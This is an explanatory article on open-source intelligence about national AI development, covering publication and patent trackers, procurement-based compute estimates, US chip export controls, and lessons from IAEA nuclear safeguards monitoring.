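# Open-source intelligence on AI development from publications, hiring, procurement and trade data

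## What open-source intelligence on AI is and how its claims are built

Open-source intelligence means drawing conclusions from records that anyone can lawfully obtain, free or for a fee. Analysts studying AI use research papers, patents, job postings, government tenders, customs data and company filings to work out what a country or company is building, usually without its help. The term comes from intelligence agencies and is unrelated to open-source software.

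*The INT of First Resort*, the 2024–2026 open-source strategy from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, defines open-source intelligence as intelligence derived only from "publicly or commercially available information" that meets a specific intelligence need. *What is OSINT, Really?*, by pangearesearch, reproduces an older definition from US law that mentions only publicly available information. The commercial part matters for AI because much of the useful data on trade and investment is in databases that charge for access. Both definitions also require the information to be used to answer a question, so a collection of downloaded tenders does not qualify on its own.

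University centres maintain several of the standing datasets. The *Country Activity Tracker*, a dashboard from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), compares countries by their AI papers, patents and private investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest in a series of broad surveys of the field, also covers public spending. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute, keeps a dataset of large clusters of AI chips. Commercial firms such as Crunchbase sell the investment data that academic trackers reuse. Journalists tend to work on single cases, such as one company's purchases or one smuggling route.

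Governments also practise open-source intelligence and act on what others find. When the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules in 2023, it said that some of the concerns behind the revision had come to light through "open-source reporting", according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Another motive is to conserve resources, as ODNI wants agencies to stop using their most sensitive collection methods for information they could have looked up.

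### What trackers try to measure

Nobody can observe a country's AI capability directly, so trackers mostly count the people, algorithms and computing power that go into it. Evidence about people comes from the affiliations listed on papers and from job advertisements. Algorithms appear in papers, patents and published models. The main records of computing power are tenders, customs data and the accounts of the companies that make and buy chips. A single paper can provide evidence on all three if it names its authors, describes a method and mentions the hardware used in the experiments.

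Algorithms are the hardest of these to track because an idea that a laboratory keeps to itself may leave no public record. Chips are easier, since they are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship and pay for.

Each of these counts is a proxy, a countable measure used in place of something that can't be observed directly. Stanford HAI counts 85 state-backed AI supercomputers in China by 2025 and 41 in North America, a ratio of about two to one. The count doesn't account for the machines' size, and it leaves out privately owned clusters, which hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity. Stanford HAI calls the figure a proxy for high-end state capacity rather than a full measure of a country's capacity.

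In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, sets out a framework for comparing nations. It separates "drivers", the conditions that cause or enable an outcome, from "signals", which describe progress towards it. Chips and engineers are drivers, and a country can have plenty of both but use them badly. The framework's indicators also cover governance and the economy, as well as science and human capital, so the three inputs are a narrower subject than national competitiveness.

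### From one tender to a claim

In an invented example, a Chinese provincial procurement site publishes a request for proposal (a buyer's call for bids) from an "Institute of Intelligent Computing". The institute wants eight "AI servers" and sets a budget ceiling of 20 million yuan. To get from this page to a claim about how much computing power the institute has, an analyst takes five steps: collecting the record, identifying the organization, classifying the purchase, estimating a quantity and checking the result.

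Collecting means saving a dated copy of the notice along with everything comparable on the site. The main risk is poor coverage, the share of the real activity that a dataset records. If the institute had rented its computing from a cloud company, or bought through a private subsidiary, the procurement site might have no record of it. Such gaps are often uneven. ETO warns that its publication counts rest mainly on English-language sources and miss many Chinese-language papers, which is a serious problem for comparisons between China and the United States. It also warns of a time lag, worst for patents, so an apparent decline in the most recent years may only reflect data that hasn't been added yet.

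Next the analyst has to identify the buyer. They may misattribute the purchase if several bodies share a name like this one, if a purchasing agent issued the notice, or if the English translation matches the wrong laboratory in a database. Even ETO, which runs its own software to match authors to countries, says that some papers remain unlinked and others may be assigned to the wrong country. Its lists of patent owners can also split one company across several spellings.

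A seller's label is weak evidence of whether a purchase is for AI. "AI servers" might process video from the campus gates, and a notice for "high-performance computing equipment" that doesn't mention AI might describe a training cluster. Keyword searches are therefore prone to both false matches and omissions. In its tally of US state laws, Stanford HAI counts only bills whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", and acknowledges that the result is probably incomplete. For federal spending, it tries to avoid overcounting by adding up money only from the point at which AI-related work first appears in an award. Otherwise, an old computing contract with a late AI component would inflate the totals for earlier years.

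Assumptions matter most when analysts estimate a quantity, which also requires some units. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip introduced in 2022) that would supply the same computing capacity.

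US export rules provide a rough figure for the H100's speed. They rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a conversion by the news site TechCrunch, in which 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or about 16,000 TPP per chip. At 16 bits per number, that is about 1,000 trillion operations a second, or 10^15 FLOP/s.

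The tender notice doesn't specify how many chips each server holds or how fast they are, so analysts have to guess both. If each of the eight servers holds eight H100s, the institute is asking for 64 H100-equivalents. If each holds four chips that run at a quarter of the H100's speed, the total is 8 × 4 × 0.25, or 8, which makes the range eightfold.

The range carries over to anything the analyst calculates from it. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the number of chips times their peak speed, times the fraction of that speed they achieve, times the seconds they run. Sixty-four H100s working for 30 days at 40% of their peak would perform about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The low estimate gives an eighth of that, and the 40% and the 30 days are also assumptions.

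Chip stock means all the AI chips that a company, a country or the world holds at a given date. A figure for it is the sum of many such estimates, converted to H100-equivalents so that they can be added together. The conversion loses some detail. TechCrunch's version treats the H100 and the newer H200 as equal because TPP measures only arithmetic, so the total doesn't reflect the H200's larger memory, which helps in running big models.

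Contract figures can overstate spending. The 20 million yuan is a ceiling, and Stanford HAI notes that the value reported for Europe's long-term purchasing agreements is typically the contract's maximum rather than the amount the buyer spent.

The last step is to check the estimate against an independent record. An award notice, which names the winner of the contract and often gives its value, would confirm that the institute went ahead, though it comes from the same officials and doesn't prove delivery. A paper in which the institute's researchers describe their hardware would be better evidence. The main risk is treating sources as independent when they share an origin. If a newspaper reports the tender and a commercial database then copies the newspaper's figure, the analyst can find three agreeing sources and still have only one record. Respected datasets can overlap too. Stanford HAI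 takes its supercomputer counts from Epoch AI, so agreement between the two on those counts confirms nothing. ODNI lists the provenance and validity of information among the risks its own analysts face when using open sources. Ground truth, such as a later disclosure, court record or inspection, would settle the matter, but most estimates are never tested against it.

The evidence supports only the claim that a body, probably the institute, requested eight servers, which would supply roughly 8 to 64 H100-equivalents if they were delivered.

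### US chip controls and the Entity List

Many claims built this way concern chips in places where US law prohibits them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that the bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export control agency, released a rule on advanced computing chips, computers and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. The rule mainly targeted China. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the bureau tightened the rule a year later to cover chips designed to fall just below the limits, and extended it to countries in the Middle East and to overseas companies headquartered in China.

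The controls have since been both tightened and loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the treatment of certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia can now ship the H200, among other chips, there under licence. Reuters reports that licensing data released by a House committee showed approvals for nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Finding an Nvidia chip in China therefore doesn't prove that it was smuggled.

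In November 2026 the bureau added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and restricted rented computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parents are in China or certain other countries. (The invented institute's 64 H100s would total about 1 million.) The rule can also reach chips already installed abroad if the data centre changes whom it serves, and a breach of that kind would create no new customs record because nothing would be shipped.

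The Entity List is a separate instrument that covers named organizations and addresses. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists those it reasonably believes to be involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or to pose a significant risk of becoming so. Exporters then need a licence to send them the goods specified in each entry, and the bureau typically reviews applications with a presumption of denial, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Historically, a company's listing has not covered its legally distinct subsidiaries. The bureau has suspended, until 10 January 2027, a rule that would extend the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026). Confusing a parent with its subsidiary can therefore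 make a lawful sale look like a violation.

### Three questions for the same record

The eight servers could help answer how large China's AI effort is, whether the institute is running a particular project, or whether somebody has broken a rule. Evidence good enough for estimating the size of the national effort can be useless for the other two questions.

In a national total the tender is one row among thousands, so a mistake about it changes little, and random mistakes partly cancel out. Even a dataset with large gaps can show a trend if the gaps stay roughly the same from year to year. The danger at this scale is a systematic difference between the things compared. Stanford HAI puts US public investment in AI for 2013–2024 at about $20.4 billion and European commitments at about $3.7 billion, but $15.9 billion of the US figure is grants, which the European figure omits because comparable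 data don't exist. On contracts alone the totals are $3.9 billion and $3.7 billion. Stanford HAI still presents the two regions separately because the US total measures spending obligations and the European total measures ceilings.

It is harder to establish that a particular project exists than to estimate a national total, because errors can't cancel out. The buyer must be the right institute, the servers must have arrived, and the institute must be using them for the suspected purpose. False matches are also a bigger problem when relevant records are rare. Suppose an analyst screens 10,000 tenders, five of which belong to a hidden project, with a filter that catches all five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter returns about 105 hits, 100 of them false, so any single hit has less than a one in twenty chance of being real. That many errors might be tolerable in a national total,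 but here the analyst needs more records about the same organization from separate sources. Finding no tender is weak evidence that no project exists, because coverage is never complete.

An accusation of rule-breaking needs all of that plus the legal facts: which chip was involved, who owned it and when, which version of the rules applied, and whether there was a licence. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows why proof of ownership is not enough. Until November 2026 companies in Singapore could buy advanced AI chips for their data centres without a licence, Reuters notes, so proof that Megaspeed owned many of them would not have shown an offence. The authorities were investigating whether it had diverted chips to China, which required powers that public records could not replace. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, requested records from Nvidia in May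 2025 and carried out on-site checks with Singapore's police before the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal probe, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

How much proof is enough also depends on the consequences of the answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security can put an organization on the Entity List on "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", which is well short of the proof a criminal conviction requires. It listed Megaspeed in November 2026. Open records often serve as a cue, which requires less proof than either. A cue is information that justifies a closer look by another method without proving a violation. The invented tender might barely qualify if the institute's name matched an entry on the list.

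## How weapons monitoring came to use open sources before 2020

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched Western physics journals and found that they had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. Fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium, had been one of the busiest subjects in physics since its discovery at the end of 1938. Flerov had helped discover a form of it in 1940 and expected to find responses from foreign physicists. He concluded that Western governments had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet program. He was right about the secrecy. Stalin authorized a project that year, but his government also had reports from spies in Britain, so it is hard to know how much the letter mattered.

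A gap in publication is evidence only if there was good reason to expect papers, so this method can't be used on a laboratory that has never published. Suppose a group of laboratories normally publishes 12 papers a year on a subject, at random intervals. The chance that it publishes none in six months is e^−6, or about 0.25%, so a gap that long needs an explanation. If the group normally publishes one paper a year, the chance is e^−0.5, or about 61%, and the same gap is almost no evidence.

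A gap in publications too large to be chance may still have an innocent cause. The journals might have reached Soviet libraries late, or the physicists might have moved to other war work such as radar, as many did. Flerov's inference was reasonable because the silence covered many people in several countries, on a subject whose main questions were still open, but he couldn't tell from it how far the work had got. A decline in publishing by AI laboratories is similarly hard to interpret, because commercial rivalry could also be an innocent explanation.

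### From declared material to the whole state

Open sources became a routine part of weapons monitoring through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept these checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors spent the first two decades on the sites and material that each state had declared, according to *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2021). They compared each state's accounts with their own measurements.

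The IAEA found it reasonable to conclude that the material under its safeguards had stayed in peaceful use in 1990. The next year, after the Gulf War, inspectors working under a UN Security Council resolution found that Iraq had hidden work on four methods of enriching uranium, or raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iraq had also separated plutonium on a laboratory scale. Mayhew cites an estimate that the program could have produced a weapon by autumn 1993 if nobody had found it.

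The 1990 conclusion covered only material that states had declared. In its report for 1991, the IAEA admitted that countries could break their agreements "without detection by the Agency", partly because it had limited information. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, likewise count Iraq's program as one that the safeguards system largely missed. Published records did not make up for the failure. Mayhew names satellite imagery as a major source of the information that led to the discovery, and the IAEA had no unit for analysing open sources until 1991.

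Iraq forced the IAEA to distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything is accurate, and a complete one, in which nothing is missing. Inspectors had concentrated on correctness, although the standard safeguards agreement covers "all" nuclear material and so had always allowed them to ask about completeness. The agency's Board of Governors confirmed this in February 1992. Later that year, inspectors found signs that North Korea had reprocessed more reactor fuel than it had declared, and the agency asked for access to more information and sites.

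The agency then began a reform effort called Programme 93+2. In 1995 the Board accepted the measures that needed no new legal powers, including better analysis of information from all sources. In 1997 the measures that required states' consent became the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to conclude. A state with a protocol in force must report on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. The reports cover research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment, and plans for future facilities. The state must also give inspectors access to more locations.

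These extra reports made open sources more useful. A scientific paper about a laboratory experiment was little help in checking a uranium inventory, but it could contradict a state's account of its research.

For states with a protocol, the IAEA now draws what it calls the "broader conclusion", meaning it has found no sign that declared material has been diverted and no sign of undeclared material or activities. According to Mayhew, reaching this conclusion for the first time takes four to ten years, sometimes longer. The agency reviews it every year, and by the end of 2020 had failed to renew it only once, for Libya in 2019. Since 2004 the agency has used the term "state-level concept" for the general practice of assessing a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole.

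Several member states objected to the concept in 2012, partly because they feared that unverified or irrelevant information might sway the IAEA's conclusions. The IAEA had called its new approach "information-driven safeguards" but dropped the phrase because it encouraged that fear. The dispute led to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which details how its staff handle open sources.

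### How analysts compare papers, trade data and declarations

Most of what the IAEA knows still comes from states and its own inspectors. In 2014 it was receiving about 700,000 entries a year in nuclear accounting reports and about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols. The agency uses open sources, in which it includes commercial satellite images, mainly to check this material. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2009), in *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration*, describe the agency as uniquely placed because its staff can compare open sources with confidential declarations and inspection reports. Outside analysts can read the same open sources but usually have no declarations to compare them with.

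Barletta and colleagues report that the agency was compiling more than 100 "state files" a year by 2009, covering each country's politics and industry as well as its nuclear science. Software filtered thousands of items a day, and analysts read hundreds of them. The agency also maps the routes by which a state could acquire material for a weapon, to help decide which information matters. Enriching uranium, for example, requires particular equipment and know-how, which analysts can look for in papers and purchases.

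The IAEA gives the example of an article on uranium conversion, the chemical process of changing uranium from one form to another. A specialist first checks whether the source is credible, such as a reputable journal, and whether the reported results contain technical flaws. The specialist then considers whether the work falls under safeguards, which may depend on whether the experimenters used nuclear material. If the work does fall under safeguards, the agency may write to the state for an explanation or send inspectors. It takes no further action on an article it judges irrelevant.

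Analysts also check declarations against one another and against unrelated datasets. If two countries do joint research, both declarations should mention it. Hospitals sometimes use depleted uranium as shielding in radiotherapy machines, so the agency can compare a country's declared stock of depleted uranium with a directory of its radiotherapy centres. The directory is useful because its compilers had no reason to make it match the nuclear accounts.

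When the records conflict, the analysts look for mistakes and then raise the matter with the state. An inconsistency is therefore a cue in the sense used earlier, and many have ordinary explanations. A separate evaluation group for each country reviews all the information together, and its report passes through several internal reviews before the Director General reports to the Board. Judgement is harder when nothing conflicts. Barletta and colleagues warn that absence of evidence is not necessarily evidence of absence. One reason is that common search engines reached only a small fraction of the relevant information, and much of the rest was in subscription databases or in languages that few of the staff could read.

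### Trade records and refused purchases

Trade data help analysts judge whether a country is capable of activities it denies. *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* (Marinova 2014) describes how IAEA analysts use trade and industry information to work out which nuclear-related equipment and materials a country can make or import, then compare the result with its declared program. If a country has bought equipment for a process it claims not to use, the purchase needs explaining, although much of this equipment has other industrial uses.

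The value of a trade record depends partly on its original purpose. *Open Source and Trade Data for Non-proliferation* (2014), a paper for an IAEA symposium, separates data that governments prepare for an international authority from data they collect for their own purposes. Customs records belong to the second group because they begin with traders' declarations to customs officers. To make these records agree with a false nuclear declaration, a government would have to control its customs service's paperwork, and it would have trouble altering the records of the country that sold the goods.

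Customs data record only goods that crossed a border. If a manufacturer refuses a buyer's request for vacuum pumps or special steel, the request leaves no customs record, even though it may reveal more about the buyer's intentions than a completed purchase of something harmless. In 2005 the IAEA's member states invited governments to share information about such enquiries and about exports they had blocked. By 2014 the IAEA was receiving around 150 reports of refused enquiries a year.

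These reports are voluntary, so their number reflects the willingness of companies and governments to report as much as the amount of suspicious buying. They are also confidential, so they are not open-source intelligence. The agency is cautious about information that one party volunteers about another country because the informant may have its own motives. Some of this information has proved accurate, and some has not proved credible.

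### Egypt and South Korea

Published papers led the IAEA to undeclared work in Egypt. Arms Control Today, citing the agency's report to its Board, says the investigation began with "open source documents" by current and former staff of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority. According to Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, the IAEA reported in February 2005 that Egypt had failed to declare 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal and 9.5 kg of thorium compounds, among other things. The Egyptian government blamed "differing interpretations" of its obligations and said all its nuclear activities were peaceful.

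The staff who wrote the documents evidently didn't think they were exposing a secret. That fits Egypt's explanation reasonably well but doesn't prove it, and Goldschmidt criticized how the agency reported on the case. The case also suggests a limit to the method. Papers are a good way to find work that a state neglected to declare, but a state determined to hide something can stop its scientists from publishing.

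South Korea's case is better documented, and open sources played a smaller role in it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes several sets of undeclared experiments, which became known in different ways.

| Undeclared work | When | Scale | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment of uranium | 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium dioxide, barely enriched | IAEA enquiry based on open sources |
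| Separation of plutonium | 1982 | Under 40 mg in solution, by South Korea's estimate | IAEA environmental samples |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | IAEA visits in 2004 |
| Laser enrichment of uranium | 2000 | 200 mg, enriched to 10% on average | South Korea's first Additional Protocol declaration |

Open sources led only to the chemical experiment, more than 20 years after it had ended. That experiment produced uranium containing 0.72% uranium-235, barely above the natural level. The laser work was more serious, with enrichment of up to 77%. The agency had asked to visit the laser laboratory in 2002 and 2003, and South Korea had refused both times, so suspicion alone had not been enough to get inspectors in. Inspectors visited in March 2004, the month after the protocol came into force, and South Korea disclosed the experiments that August. In November the Board's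 chairman called the failure to report a matter of "serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant (IAEA, 2004).

Outside analysts had misjudged South Korea. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, most of them assumed that the government would follow the rules strictly and restrain its more ambitious nuclear scientists. This was a sensible assumption because South Korea gained a great deal from its reputation as a reliable nuclear customer and had promised in a 1992 declaration with North Korea not to acquire enrichment or plutonium facilities.

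South Korea said that its scientists had carried out the experiments without official knowledge or authorization, and that only the president of their institute had approved the laser work, which involved about 14 scientists. If this is true, the analysts may have understood the government's wishes correctly, but an assessment of what a state wants can easily miss what a small group in one of its laboratories is doing.

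### What AI lacks that nuclear monitoring depends on

The IAEA can weigh nuclear material and test its composition. It defines 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. Small traces of nuclear material also last for years. In South Korea, samples taken in 1997 from a shielded chamber next to a research reactor contained two particles that were evidence of a plutonium experiment about 15 years earlier. Further analysis showed that the experiment took place no later than 1982. There is no comparable way to test an AI chip for what it computed in an earlier decade.

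Uranium has civilian uses, but its composition helps distinguish them from weapons uses. South Korea's chemical experiment was meant to test a way of making reactor fuel at 3% enrichment, far below the level its laser experiments reached. An H100 training a forbidden model, however, is physically the same chip as one running a customer-service chatbot.

Developing algorithms leaves even less evidence to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls chips and data centres the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. He cites a study which found that about half the technical innovations used in the large language models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3 had required less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do that much computation in under four days. Scher adds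 that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers need more chips to test them properly, which makes their work easier to notice.

Some nuclear weapons work is similarly hard to see. Allison and Herzog point out that the final stages of making a weapon can take place in small laboratories, so monitors have long concentrated on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, which tends to require large plants or give off detectable emissions. A bomb needs one of these materials, so monitoring their production constrains every later step. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but they constrain research much less because eight can be enough for a useful experiment and an organization can own thousands for legitimate reasons.

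The IAEA also has countries' declarations to check, while no country files an equivalent account of its AI research with an international inspectorate. Scher expects the agency's monitoring of scientific literature to work well for public AI research, but mainly against rule-breakers who aren't trying to hide. Like the Egyptian scientists, they would publish what they had done.

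## The first trackers of papers, patents and authors

AI researchers in the 2010s published most of their work, often as preprints, which are papers put online before peer review. Analysts had far too much to read and little reason to ask what was going unpublished, so the first trackers mainly produced counts. Stanford's AI Index appeared in 2017. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which runs the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), opened in 2019. In 2023 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, launched its Critical Technology Tracker.

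### What the trackers count

The AI Index mostly compiles other organizations' figures, and for several years it took its paper counts from CSET. ASPI ranks countries by their share of the most-cited 10% of papers in each field. China led in 37 of 44 technologies in the first edition of that ranking. ASPI says the ranking measures research performance and cautions that turning research into products is a separate matter.

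ETO's counts come from its Merged Academic Corpus. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus reports more than 280 million articles from five sources, including arXiv, the preprint server that most AI researchers use, and OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. The corpus holds only public research. ETO warns that militaries and companies may never write up their work, and that it cannot know how much hidden research exists. The public records are also incomplete, since 21% of the articles have no author data and 51% have no abstract.

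ETO says that, as a rule of thumb, the lag in its paper counts mainly affects the latest two years. In April 2026, Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) presented CSET's figures only up to 2024.

ETO groups all the patent documents that cover one invention and assigns the group to the country where the inventor first filed. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* notes that about half of the applications at the US patent office come from overseas, so the figures don't show how many AI patents Americans own. The investment figures cover only privately held companies, so they leave out companies such as Google and Microsoft. ETO explains that investors rarely disclose their individual contributions, so if a Chinese fund puts $1 million into a US start-up's $100 million funding round, the whole $100 million counts as investment with Chinese participation.

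ETO also kept a dataset on hundreds of individual companies, the Private-Sector AI Indicators. ETO's *Documentation* for the dataset describes counts of each company's papers and patents over ten years, and estimates of its AI workforce from LinkedIn profiles. The dataset could include only what companies chose to make public, and its measure of "recent" patent growth typically covered a period three to six years in the past. ETO last updated the dataset in October 2025 and archived it on 11 May 2026.

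### How software recognizes an AI paper

Nobody can read 280 million articles to find the ones about AI, so CSET at first relied on keywords, 104 in English and 35 in Chinese. But researchers' vocabulary changes quickly, and many abstracts use only obscure terms. In *Identifying AI Research* (2023), Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham found that the keyword list caught only half of the papers from the top AI conferences.

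CSET now identifies AI papers with a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort items into categories. The examples come from arXiv, where authors tag their papers by subject and volunteer editors correct the tags. Papers with any of six computer science tags are positive examples: artificial intelligence, language, computer vision, machine learning, multi-agent systems and robotics. The rest are negative examples. CSET starts with SPECTER, a language model for scientific text, and trains it to predict the tags from titles and abstracts. It can then run the classifier on papers that aren't on arXiv.

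The usual measures of such a program are precision, the share of the papers it flags that are about AI, and recall, the share of all AI papers that it flags. On arXiv papers held out of training, Schoeberl and colleagues measured 89% precision and 87% recall, up from 83% and 85% for CSET's 2019 version. At those rates, in a collection with 1,000 AI papers, the classifier would find 870 and miss 130. It would also flag about 108 papers on other subjects, for a total of 978. That total is nearly right even though 238 papers are misclassified. A ranking of countries is reliable only if both kinds of error are spread evenly across the countries.

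The test used arXiv papers, and nobody knows whether its results hold for the wider literature, which has no expert labels to check against. Schoeberl and colleagues instead ran four methods on about 72 million papers and compared what they flagged. The methods were the keywords, the classifier, a system that scores papers by their similarity to descriptions of each field, and a map of papers that cite one another. Together they flagged five million papers, but all four agreed on only about 595,000.

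China's share of the flagged papers was 35% with the citation map, 38% with the classifier and 44% with keywords. The US share was 13% or 14% with all three methods. An analyst who switched from the citation map to keywords between two editions of a report could mistakenly report a nine-point rise in China's share.

Some of the apparent errors of CSET's classifier reflect disagreement about what counts as AI. It missed about a fifth of the papers from top AI conferences, including a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, which arguably isn't about AI. *An ensemble approach for research article classification* reports that another method found around 97% of AI articles in the commercial index Web of Science, at 92% precision. That test used a different set of hand-labelled papers, so the figures don't prove that the method would beat CSET's classifier on the same material.

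Papers on narrower subjects are harder to classify. ETO also has a classifier for papers on AI safety. When CSET researchers independently labelled the same 256 papers, they agreed on only 75% of them, and the classifier reached 73% precision and 80% recall. Accuracy for any one line of AI research is likely to be closer to these figures than to those for AI as a whole.

### How counting rules reorder countries

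ETO gives a full credit to every country with at least one author on a paper. Fractional counting divides one credit among those countries, so a paper by authors in two countries gives each country half. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) calls fractional counting the "gold standard" because the growth of co-authorship inflates simple totals. That may be too strong, since full credit is a reasonable way to count how many papers a country took part in. Fractional credit better estimates how much of the work a country did, provided the co-authors contributed about equally.

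An invented example shows how much depends on such choices. A database holds 110 AI papers. Researchers in country A wrote 50 of them alone. Researchers in country B wrote 30 alone and another 30 with colleagues in country C. A's researchers wrote four of the 11 most-cited papers, and B's wrote or co-wrote the other seven. A's researchers also published 40 papers in their own language, in journals that the database doesn't cover.

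| Counting rule | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 50 | 60 | B |
| Fractional credit | 50 | 45 | A |
| Most-cited 10%, full credit | 4 | 7 | B |
| Full credit, with A's missing journals | 90 | 60 | A |

Real rankings disagree in the same way. Stanford's 2025 AI Index put China first in 2023 with 23.2% of the world's AI papers, but found that US institutions contributed the most to that year's 100 most-cited papers. ASPI uses a looser threshold, the top 10% of papers by citations, and puts China ahead in most technologies. A high threshold counts so few papers that a handful of laboratories can decide the result. A low one gives more weight to a large body of solid work, but also to researchers who mainly cite their compatriots.

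The last row of the table describes China's position fairly well. CSET's corpus once included the main database of Chinese journals, but foreign organizations have since lost access, which ETO attributes to Chinese policies. This makes ETO's current figures hard to compare with its older ones, since the missing journals could account for part of any apparent decline in China's output. The classifier also needs an English title or abstract, as Our World in Data points out.

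### Tracing people through author lists

A paper usually names its authors and their employers, so an analyst who sorts one person's papers by date gets a rough career history. It might begin at a university in Beijing, pass through California and end at a company in Hangzhou. The history includes only jobs and degrees that led to a publication, so three years at a US company without publishing would not appear in it.

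The catalogue must also group papers by the same person. This is especially difficult for Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, because names with different characters often have the same spelling. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) checked the records of 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. In OpenAlex, 87 of the Chinese scholars had more than one record and 72 had none, compared with 54 and 108 of the Americans, respectively.

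An author record that mixes several people is more misleading than one person's work split across two records. Zhao and Chen found 40 records in the catalogue of Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, that each mixed several Chinese scholars, compared with five for the Americans. They also found the name "zhang, zhiguo" in OpenAlex with three unrelated sets of institutions, probably three different people. Their benchmark is also imperfect, because they used language models with web search to establish who had written what.

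Matching authors to their employers also produces errors. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports that its matching is more than 98% precise for most academic institutions but less precise for companies and small institutes. OpenAlex staff checked 192 organizations on government watch lists, including the Entity List, and removed 6,191 false links to them. One had connected a division of a Japanese engineering company to a Chinese organization on the Entity List because both had "System Equipment" in their names. The false links were about a quarter of 1% of those screened, which is negligible in a national count but serious for a researcher whose grant depends on the match. OpenAlex advises analysts to read the affiliation on the paper itself before they rely on a match.

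### DeepSeek's authors

The best-known use of this method is a study of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised US competitors and investors in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, written for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, Zegart and Johnston (2025) collected the names of all 223 people listed as authors on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found OpenAlex records for 211 of them and employers or universities for 201.

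Of those 201 people, 197 had listed at least one Chinese institution, and 111 (55%) had listed no others. Only 49 had any US affiliation, 31 of them for a single year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train leading AI researchers largely by itself, a source of strength that US export controls can't affect.

They also disputed press reports that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced staff. The evidence for their view is mixed. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author on a comparable OpenAI document. DeepSeek's median h-index was slightly higher, at 7 compared with OpenAI's 6. A person's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each.

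Some of the US affiliations look wrong. The study's list includes Pfizer, Amgen, several hospitals and Zero to Three, a charity for infants and toddlers. It also credits a DeepSeek author called Minghua Zhang with more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where an atmospheric scientist of the same name has been on the faculty for many years. Wenfeng Liang is listed as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but press profiles of DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, describe him as studying at Zhejiang University and then running a hedge fund in Hangzhou. OpenAlex does sometimes mix different people's records. In *Significant errors in author information*, a post on the OpenAlex user forum, Augustyn (2026) reported a record that seemed to combine an author with a biomedical researcher.

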